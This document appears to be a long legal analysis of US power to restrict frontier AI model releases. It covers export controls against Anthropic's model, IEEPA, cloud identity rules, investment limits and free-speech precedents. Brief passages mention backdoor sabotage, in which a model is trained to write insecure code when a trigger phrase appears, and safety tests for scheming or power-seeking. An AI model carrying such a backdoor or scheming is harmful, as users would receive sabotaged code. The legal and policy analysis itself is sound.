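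Mayer Brown also points out that ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a machine or a program, and that Lutnick did not identify the item. Commerce could say that Mythos 5 is technology for developing attack software, but it would then have to explain why a tool that can write such software is itself "information" about it. A developer would want to prove something close to this under IEEPA's informational-materials exception, so if the government won on this point, developers could use the same argument against it in a later IEEPA case.

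### Whether hosted access is an export

The EAR treat disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Lutnick's letter relied on deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. But Fable 5's customers only sent prompts and received answers.

Commerce's own statements favour Anthropic's customers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued advisory opinions stating that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the agency's website in late June 2026. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing.

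The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. The government would likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make model access a release either. The argument is good, but distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a large program, and a court might care about the difference.

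Rozenshtein also suggests the government could argue that some answers, such as instructions for an attack tool, might themselves be controlled technology, which the provider plainly sends to the user. That theory could justify blocking particular outputs, but it is a weaker basis for closing every foreign account, because most foreign customers were asking about other things. Lutnick did not rely on it, since he imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention individual outputs.

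Commerce's case is clearest for foreign employees who handle the weights, because giving them the weights probably releases technology. A court might therefore uphold the order for those employees while rejecting it for customers. Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later.

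In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of items that fall under the EAR. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote in late June. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat it as a sign that present law does not already give Commerce that power. It is only a modest sign, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a House vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The three advisory opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency understood "export" before it had a reason to want a broader meaning.

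Commerce's claim over hosted customers looks more likely wrong than right. If the bill became law, the government would have a much stronger case, but it would still need a valid control on the model the foreigner was using.

### Published models

The EAR do not apply to published software, which broadly means software that anyone may obtain and pass on. The Harvard essay calls this exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic. It seems a weak one for Fable 5, because the public could use the model but nobody could get a copy.

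The exclusion matters far more for open weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because no one can contain them once they are public. In release A, Commerce would have to act before the upload, while the weights are still unpublished and might fall under the EAR. But the government would then be using a rule that excludes published material to prevent publication. A developer would have a serious argument that the rule does not allow this, and a free-speech argument as well.

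Export controls would do little to stop the other two example releases. In C, the company serves only verified Americans, so a letter like Lutnick's would affect its foreign staff and perhaps nobody else. In D, the Chinese weights are entering the United States, and ECRA does not cover imports.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, in the federal trial court in Washington. Legion is based in San Jose and makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans.

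Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, MLex reported. It relied on ECRA and the Administrative Procedure Act as well as the informational-materials exception. It asked the judge to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime, arguing that a company that falls behind while its access is suspended cannot catch up later. TikTok won its first injunction in 2020 partly on similar evidence about lost users.

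Legion's position was harder than TikTok's in one important way, because ECRA exempts what Commerce does under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on judicial review. A company can still claim that Commerce went beyond the statute, but it must show a plain violation of a clear statutory limit, the standard the federal appeals court in Washington applied in 2022 when it rejected such a claim by FedEx. Legion could have argued that access to a hosted service is clearly not an export. The government would have answered that the question is open, and that might have been enough to win under this standard.

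No judge ruled on these issues. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process".

HSF Kramer concludes from the episode that negotiating with regulators may bring faster and better results than suing. That may have been true for Anthropic, which had its main product back in 19 days. But one example is weak evidence for general advice, especially since TikTok won its first injunction nine days after filing suit. Negotiation also has a drawback for other developers, because the government can still send the same kind of letter again without any court having decided whether it is lawful.

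Anthropic was more willing to sue in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In August, a judge in California found the label unlawful and retaliatory, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). In a related case, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Neither case concerned export controls, but the second suggests that judges in Washington, where Legion sued, may accept a security rationale that judges elsewhere would reject.

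### What the government has done since

Officials have linked the voluntary framework to the threat of another order. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers who stay outside the process in Trump's executive order now know that his agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. He said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation meant more national security.

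The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank calls it "voluntary" in name only. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered.

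Some secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, for which models face review. That seems sensible, because a developer cannot easily comply with a voluntary process, or decide to refuse, without knowing whether it applies to its model.

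In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further than Kessler. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said yes and cited earlier limits on exporting encryption. He said the government had put Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company's refusal to pull back the model. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and manages its relations with the laboratories.

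Michael's statement helps the government as a deterrent but could weaken its case in court. Section 744.22 allows a licence requirement because of a risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence, and does not mention a company's failure to cooperate. A developer that received a similar letter after declining a voluntary review could quote Michael as evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. ECRA limits judicial review, so it is uncertain whether a judge would consider that evidence.

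Congress could still create a mandatory system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing. A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would provide for independent audits and security testing of frontier models. Anthropic has also asked for a statute, arguing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process that applies to every developer.

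### Why the government used export-control law

Officials have not publicly explained why they chose ECRA over IEEPA, so any explanation is an inference. The two laws differ in several ways that would have mattered to a government in a hurry.

| Question | IEEPA | ECRA and the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Must the president declare an emergency? | Yes | No |
| What foreign connection does the order need? | A foreign interest in property | An export, or a release to a foreign person |
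| Does it cover foreigners' use of a hosted model? | Probably, through their contracts | Disputed |
| Does it protect information? | Yes, through the informational-materials exception | Only published material |
| Can a company sue under the Administrative Procedure Act? | Yes, against an agency's action | Mostly not |
| Does it cover imports? | Yes | No |

Speed is the most likely reason the government used export controls instead of IEEPA. Commerce already had a standard form of letter, staff who knew how to use it and no duty to publish it. An IEEPA order would have required the president to declare a new emergency or make awkward use of the 2019 one, which was mainly about foreign technology entering the country. The president would also have had to report to Congress. The Supreme Court had ruled against the IEEPA tariffs less than four months earlier, which may have made government lawyers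 wary of another new use of the statute.

The informational-materials exception gave the government another reason to avoid IEEPA, but there is no evidence that anyone considered it in the hours before the letter went out. The exception would probably matter more in a future case. If a court held that hosted access is not an export, the government could turn to IEEPA, under which OFAC's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. It would then have to persuade a judge that the exception does not protect a model's answers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government avoid choosing between export controls and IEEPA for foreign users.

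Neither statute clearly authorizes a ban on purely domestic use. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June because Anthropic could not tell them apart from its foreign customers. A company that can check nationality could keep serving Americans.

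## Emergency rules for cloud customers, investors and foreign software

Training and running a frontier model takes computers and money. Presidents have used IEEPA to regulate foreigners' use of American computers and Americans' investment in foreign AI companies, and to remove foreign software from the American market. These rules mostly fall outside the informational-materials exception, but they have little effect on an American company that releases its own model.

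### Identity checks for cloud customers

Foreign hackers often rent servers from American cloud companies, attack American targets from them, and move to new servers before investigators can obtain records. On 19 January 2021, Trump (2021) issued Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The order relied on the emergency Barack Obama declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks rather than declaring a new one, so a foreign threat was already on record. The foreign interest is also easy to show, because the foreign customer is a party to the rental contract.

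The order covers "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. A company that rents servers to train a model is using such a service. Someone who types questions into a chatbot probably isn't, because the provider has already chosen the software. The distinction is less clear for an AI agent service that gives each customer a virtual computer to run code on.

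Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose the rules, but it took three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require each provider to write a customer identification programme. The provider would first determine whether the customer and its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who control at least 25% of the customer or otherwise have substantial control over it, were US persons. If they all were, the provider would have no further duties for that account. Anyone located in the United States counts as a US person, so a French student in Boston would need no further checks. A Delaware company whose main owner lived in Paris would need them.

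Providers would have to collect foreign customers' and owners' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used to reach the account. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce left them out as too burdensome. Providers would have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, but could choose their own verification methods if these let them form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify their programmes to Commerce every year. A provider with a good enough programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from these duties.

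IEEPA's power to demand records gives these identity rules a firm legal basis. The rules also apply regardless of what the customer computes.

### Resellers and reports on training runs

A hacker can avoid a provider's checks by renting its servers through a foreign reseller. Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 therefore told Commerce to cover foreign resellers. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider could deal only with foreign resellers whose identification programmes met the same standard. It would have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If a reseller did not fix its failings, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

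Under Biden's order, a provider would also have to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions for such a model separately. Until it did, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations on a single cluster able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

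A provider would have to report a transaction once it had "knowledge" of it, which includes being aware that the transaction was highly probable. It could not escape this duty by avoiding the facts. Commerce gave examples of transactions that would require a report. In one, an American company buys shares in a foreign company and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. In another, an American company agrees to train a small model for a foreign customer, and changes during training make the model more capable than planned.

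The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. That seems right, since almost any capable general-purpose model can help a hacker write code or deceptive emails. The definition also listed generating disinformation as an example of malicious cyber activity. Trump's 2021 order had defined that activity more narrowly, as compromising computers, networks or the information on them. Including disinformation could have caused legal trouble, because Judge Carl Nichols had treated the government's wish to stop propaganda as evidence that the TikTok bans regulated information.

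### Special measures against foreign accounts

Identity checks and reports only give the government information. Trump's 2021 order also lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit foreign accounts or impose conditions on them, which it calls special measures. The Secretary can take these measures against a foreign person who has a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of supplying those services to people who do. The Secretary can also take them against everyone in a foreign country if a significant number of people there do the same.

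The Secretary must first consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The order also requires the Secretary to consider the cost to American providers and to legitimate business. When the target is a particular person, the Secretary must also consider whether a milder step would be enough. Doing so would help the government in court, since Commerce lost one of the TikTok rulings partly because it had ignored an obvious alternative. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, a measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

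The proposal is inconsistent about how soon a special measure would take effect. Its introduction says 30 days after publication, but under the text of the rule, providers would not have to comply until at least 180 days after the Secretary's decision. The longer period would make special measures almost useless against a training run that lasts two months.

The power to impose conditions comes closest to a power to require testing. Commerce could perhaps let companies from a country with many hackers rent large clusters only if they tested each model's hacking ability before copying it off the servers. The test would address the declared threat, and the condition would apply to a foreigner's account. But the Secretary would first need evidence of cyberattacks through American cloud services, and no such measure could apply to an American developer.

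### What commenters objected to

Commerce received 21 comments after it asked for advice in September 2021, before anyone had proposed the training-run reports. Commenters generally accepted identity checks, and many supported record-keeping. Most wanted Commerce to weigh the costs, which they expected to be substantial. Some said that skilled hackers would evade the checks, and others said that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if they feared losing their accounts. Commenters also raised concerns about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law, and about whether the rules would cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Commerce left those subsidiaries out of its definition of an American provider.

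The objection about evasion is strong for ordinary hacking, because an attacker may need only one cheap server and can rent it in dozens of countries. It is weaker for training a frontier model, because a customer who needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has few suppliers and can't easily hide the size of the order. The risk of losing business applies in both cases, and it would increase as foreign companies built more large data centres.

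### What the 2025 revocation left in place

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the 2024 proposal as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, whose summary is based on a March 2025 copy. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn the proposal since. Cloud providers therefore seem to have none of these duties now, although the order behind some of them remains in effect.

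| Proposed duty | Order it depends on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify foreign customers | Trump's 2021 order | No final rule, but the order seems to remain in force |
| Obey special measures | Trump's 2021 order | The same |
| Make foreign resellers verify their customers | Mainly Biden's 2023 order | Main basis revoked |
| Report foreign customers' training runs | Biden's 2023 order | Basis revoked |

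The 2021 order did not depend on Biden's, because it amended the 2015 emergency. The House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, which reproduces a further order Biden sent to Congress in January 2025, lists the 2021 order among the amendments.

Commerce could probably use the 2021 order to recreate the reseller duties, since the order requires providers to verify anyone who sublets their servers and gives the Secretary all of the president's IEEPA powers for the order's purposes. The requirement to report training runs would be harder to recreate, because those purposes are to deter foreign hackers and help investigate them, and most foreign companies that train large models aren't hackers. Commerce could argue that a powerful model is itself a hacking tool, but new language from the president would be a much safer basis.

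### The 2026 export rule on remote computing

The government has since addressed part of this problem through export controls. Commerce had not treated renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, regulates the chips instead of the rental of their computing power. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in China, Macau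 or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the rule also formally removed the export control on the weights of closed models, which had never been enforced.

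The threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance is low by the standards of frontier training. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the threshold. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would need around ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's temporary test. The new rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the training-run reports would have, but only if they are linked to the listed countries.

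The rule probably does not cover computing rented inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the problem as data centres in third countries, and chips installed in Virginia, for example, have not left the country. But the text also refers to data centres "wherever located", so the rule might cover domestic rentals too.

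### A French company rents an American cluster

Suppose a French company signs a contract with an American provider to train a model in Virginia, using 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster that just meets Biden's temporary test. Training would take about 58 days with the cluster running at 40% of its theoretical speed.

If the 2024 proposal had become final and Biden's order had survived, the provider would have had to verify the French company and its main owners before opening the account. It would also have had to send Commerce a report within 15 days of the transaction, or within 30 days if the company had rented through a foreign reseller. Either way, Commerce would probably have received the report before the training ended.

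In the report, the provider would have told Commerce who the customer was, how it paid, and which internet addresses it used. The provider would also have given the estimated number of operations, the type of chip, and the expected start and end dates, and described how the weights would be protected and any thefts of weights in the previous four years. It would not have had to include the training data, safety test results or release plans. Commerce could have asked for more, but the provider might not have known the answers, since it was only renting out machines.

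The proposal would not have required the company to wait for approval. The provider would have had grounds to refuse the account if it could not verify the company's identity. Commerce could have used a special measure only if it linked the company, or enough people in France, to cyberattacks. Even then, the training might have finished before the 180-day delay ended. Today Commerce would not receive the report either.

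Other laws could still apply. A provider cannot legally serve a customer whose property OFAC has blocked. According to Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm, Commerce also warned in May 2025 that cloud services used to train models for companies headquartered in China may need a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Neither restriction would stop a provider from serving an ordinary French company.

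The president could stop the training with a new order under IEEPA, because the French company has a clear interest in the contract and the servers are within reach of American law. The order would still have to address a foreign threat. The informational-materials exception would be a weak defence at this stage because of OFAC's rule on unfinished works.

The company's position would improve once training finished. The president could try to freeze the weights while they were on American servers, and the foreign interest would be even clearer because a French company would own them. But the order would now stop a finished file from leaving the country, and if weights are information, the exception protects that export. Once the company had copied the weights to France, IEEPA could not stop it from publishing them there. The government could act only against Americans who hosted or downloaded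 the model, so the case would resemble release D, the Chinese company's open weights.

The government's legal case is therefore strongest before training, when it can stop the cloud rental with little risk that the informational-materials exception will prevent this. At that point, however, it cannot yet test the model. After training, it might have evidence that the model is dangerous, but the company would have a better argument that the exception protects the weights.

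### Limits on American investment in foreign AI

The Treasury's outbound-investment rule, 31 CFR part 850, restricts how Americans may finance Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems, advanced chips or quantum technology. It covers share purchases, joint ventures and some loans. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and carries out an August 2023 IEEPA order in which Biden declared an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies.

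Under the rule, an American may not invest in a covered Chinese company that is developing an AI model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or more than 10^24 if the model learns mainly from biological sequences. If the training used between 10^23 operations and the applicable limit, the investment is allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury. The rule also covers some uses of AI regardless of computing power. For example, it bans investment in systems designed exclusively for military use. Most purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt.

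In December 2025, Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. The act added the programme to the Defense Production Act and extended it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations, and the existing rule continues in the meantime. The programme will then no longer depend on a president renewing an emergency each year. Congress similarly passed a statute on TikTok in 2024.

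The informational-materials exception is unlikely to block an investment ban because a share purchase is not an import or export of information. A Chinese company might argue that losing American money would prevent it from training and publishing a model, but the effect on information would be remote and the model would not yet exist. The rule's practical weakness is that the company can look for money elsewhere. The rule also has almost no effect on an American developer, except when it invests in a Chinese company or sets up a joint venture with one.

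### Kaspersky and Chinese open-weight models

Executive Order 13873 declared the 2019 emergency that Trump later used against TikTok and WeChat. It lets Commerce prohibit dealings in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, if the dealings pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce's rules cover software as well as equipment and list AI among the technologies officials may review. They also treat hosting an application for consumers to download as a transaction.

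In June 2024, Commerce used these rules for the first time to ban a company's products. It barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans starting 20 July and from sending updates after 29 September. Officials reasoned that Russia could order the company to hand over customers' data, install malicious code through an update or withhold updates. Antivirus software has deep access to the computer it protects, so the risk was easy to explain. People who already had the software could lawfully keep using it.

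The ban did not cover Kaspersky's threat reports, training or consulting if they were purely informational or educational. This helped the ban avoid conflict with IEEPA's exception for informational materials. Kaspersky closed its American business within months, and no court seems to have decided whether the exception protected the software itself.

Commerce's reasons for banning Kaspersky are harder to apply to Chinese open-weight models. The developer would be subject to Chinese law, and a model that processes text is plainly information technology under Commerce's rules. But an American company can run downloaded weights on its own computers without sending data to China or accepting updates, and the Chinese developer may have no remaining interest in that copy. The reasons apply much better to a chatbot that runs on the Chinese company's servers, because the company receives every prompt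 and can change the model at any time.

Sabotage would be the best reason for a ban on weights. A developer could train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and a user might not find the flaw by inspecting the file. Even if weights are information, that reason would probably satisfy Nichols's purpose test, provided Commerce kept concerns about propaganda out of its official record. Judge Wendy Beetlestone's effects test would be harder to satisfy, since a complete ban would also stop Americans from importing the model for harmless uses.

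A narrower rule would have a much better chance. In January 2025 Commerce used the same order to restrict Chinese and Russian software in systems that drive cars or connect them to outside networks. A similar rule could bar Chinese models from controlling power stations or water plants, while letting anyone download the models for research or translation. The car rule exempts most open-source software, but it defines open-source software as human-readable source code, so Commerce would have to decide separately how to treat open weights.

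Enforcement would also be a problem, since foreign sites would keep offering copies. Commerce could forbid Americans to run the model, because its rules cover the use of foreign technology as well as its sale, but it chose not to impose such a ban on Kaspersky's existing users. A ban on use would be even harder to enforce for model weights, because a developer can retrain and rename a Chinese model until few people know where it came from.

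### Why these rules seldom reach an American release

Rules on computing and investment are less likely to conflict with the exception because they regulate the use of machines and the supply of cash to companies. A customer can rent a processor, and an investor can buy shares, without anyone sending a book, a film or a finished model across the border. The government can also justify these rules on grounds unrelated to what people read, such as tracing a hacker. By contrast, the Justice Department had to narrow the definition of information to make its rule on sales of personal data work.

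Some cloud rules could still conflict with the exception. Commerce's definition of infrastructure includes content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages and videos near the people who view them. A special measure against every account in a foreign country could therefore take that country's newspapers off American servers, and it would face the same objection as the hosting bans on TikTok. A nationwide measure would need to exempt publishers to avoid that objection, which a measure against one hacking group would not face.

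The features that protect these rules from the exception also make them a poor way to control an American release. Each rule depends on a foreign customer, a foreign company seeking investment or a foreign supplier. An American developer that trains its own model in the United States is none of these, even if it rents servers from another American company. When it publishes the weights, as in release A, the people who download them don't become its cloud customers. Releases B and C offer hosted access, but their users send prompts to software the developer has chosen, so the proposed identity rules would probably not apply to those users either.

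Foreign investment may give the government a little more influence. Frontier developers need huge amounts of capital, and a president could use IEEPA to stop a foreign fund from buying more shares in one of them if the purchase posed a foreign threat. That could make the developer's next model harder to finance, but the developer could still release any model it had already trained.

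## Free-speech limits on orders that the exception does not reach

Even if a court decided that the informational-materials exception does not cover a model, or Congress passed a new law without the exception, the order would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Unlike the exception, the First Amendment covers speech that never crosses a border, so it could protect even release C, the hosted service for Americans only. But it allows some restrictions if the government can justify them.

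### Prior restraint and the levels of scrutiny

The government needs little more than a sensible reason for a rule that does not restrict speech. When a rule does restrict speech, the legal test depends on whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what someone says. A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, while a ban on using loudspeakers to criticize the mayor is content-based.

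Content-based rules face strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court remarked in June 2025 that it had only once found a law that passed this test in a First Amendment case. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, under which the rule must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

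A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Test results from a particular model would be better evidence than speculation, but a new model's effects are usually open to dispute,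 unlike those of a hydrogen bomb.

A duty to obtain a licence before speaking is also a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed such schemes only with safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must go to court and prove its case if it wants to suppress the film.

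### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and in source code. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and the department decided that he needed a licence to export the program. Bernstein sued. In late 1996, shortly before Bernstein won his first ruling on prior restraint, President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department. The export statute behind Commerce's rules had lapsed in 1994, so the rules rested on IEEPA, and Bernstein added a claim that they violated the informational-materials exception.

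In 1997, Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim. Bernstein argued that the exclusion for export-controlled items covered only items already controlled in April 1994, when Congress last amended the exception. Patel thought it would be odd for Congress to let the president decide which exports were sensitive but freeze the list on one date. Encryption software therefore fell within the exclusion, and she did not need to decide whether software is information.

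Patel's reasoning would help a government that put AI weights on the control list today. It may also help with the problem that the exclusion cites a repealed statute, because she treated encryption as controlled under the 1979 export act even though that act had lapsed. The support is weak because neither side disputed the point and the cited sections had not yet been repealed.

Bernstein won on the First Amendment instead. The government said that it controlled encryption software because of what the software does, not because of any information it contains. Patel answered that the rules still required scientists to get permission before using source code in teaching, publishing or writing to colleagues. Commerce had 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. It had no real standards for deciding, and a rejected applicant could not go to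 court. The rules also let people export the same code in a printed book but not on a disk. The government's lawyers conceded that this difference hindered only foreigners who lacked the skill to turn the printed code into a working program.

A rule requiring licences for open weights under current export law could fail for similar reasons. ECRA exempts most of Commerce's decisions from ordinary judicial review, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic had no end date. Courts have more power to review licensing decisions under IEEPA, but OFAC has no fixed deadline for granting licences.

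Patel suspended her injunction during the appeal, according to the entry *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* in Clearinghouse, a database of civil-rights litigation. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her in 1999 but did not extend its protection to the object code that computers run. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. Bernstein had waited more than seven years, and his case left no binding precedent.

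Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computer law. The trial judge thought that source code was too functional to count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit disagreed because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back because the rules had changed. The opinion addresses only free speech, not IEEPA's exception.

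Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS that unlocks encrypted DVDs. Film studios won an injunction against him under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech, and that even a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But DeCSS could unlock a film as soon as someone ran it, whether or not anyone understood the code. The court held that the law targeted this function, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the injunction, which also barred Corley from linking to copies elsewhere.

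*Corley* is the most useful of these precedents for the government. Like the DeCSS code in that case, model weights work without anyone reading them, so a court that treated them as speech might still call a restriction content-neutral. However, DeCSS had one main use, and banning it affected little else. A ban on a general-purpose model would also stop people from using it for translation, teaching and programming. If those uses count as speech, the ban would burden far more speech than the injunction against Corley did.

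### Whether models are speech

Mark and Scher would protect a model's algorithms and outputs but not its weights. They would protect algorithms because engineers write, discuss and teach them, and outputs because they are the speech of the person who uses the model, much as a corporation's spending can amplify the speech of its members. They consider weights more like object code, because weights instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one. That comparison is the main weakness of their account, because *Corley* did not treat difficulty of reading as a reason to deny protection, although weights are also not simply an ordinary text in a form that is hard to read.

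Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that no person means to convey what a model writes, because the developer built a system that can produce almost any sentence and the user does not know the answer before it appears. If he is right, the government could regulate dangerous outputs without meeting the usual First Amendment tests.

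The Constitution also protects listeners, which is a difficulty for Salib. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before they could receive it. Salib would reply that a listener's right depends on there being a speaker, as there was in 1965. That reply is reasonable when a model's answer stays private, but much less persuasive once a user adopts the text and publishes it. A court would probably protect that text, and might then ask how far a ban on the model prevents people from writing it.

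The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, does not separate weights from outputs. In a 2026 essay on the restrictions against Anthropic, it argues that people need access to AI tools to express themselves, and that limits on access raise the same concerns as the old encryption controls. It considers export controls especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. It also objects that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. If true, this objection is strong, because a government that restricts one model but not its equals will struggle to show that the restriction is necessary. The argument that code is speech is weaker, because Corley lost even though his code was speech.

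| | Weights | Outputs | A duty to get permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher | Probably not protected | Protected as the user's speech | Lawful with clear standards, deadlines and court review |
| EFF | Limits on access raise speech concerns | The same | Suspect without fair standards, though real dangers may justify limited rules |
| Salib | Not the main subject | Not protected | Much easier to justify |

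Mark and Scher support licensing but expect developers to challenge it. They think safety tests could count as content-neutral because they measure dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power, rather than opinions. They admit that a judge might disagree, since most tests consist of reading what a model writes. Training a model to pass a test can also change its answers on other subjects. In research they cite, models trained to write insecure code became malicious in conversations unrelated to code.

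The comparison between blocking bioweapon instructions and banning conduct seems too optimistic. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a ban on teaching specific skills to terrorist groups was content-based because it depended on what the teacher said. A rule against explaining how to make a pathogen looks similar. A test of whether a model can break out of its computer would be easier to defend as content-neutral.

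A content-neutral licensing scheme may need fewer safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without the full protections of *Freedman*. But a park permit controls where and when people gather, and they can say the same things elsewhere, whereas an AI licence would control whether the public could use a model at all.

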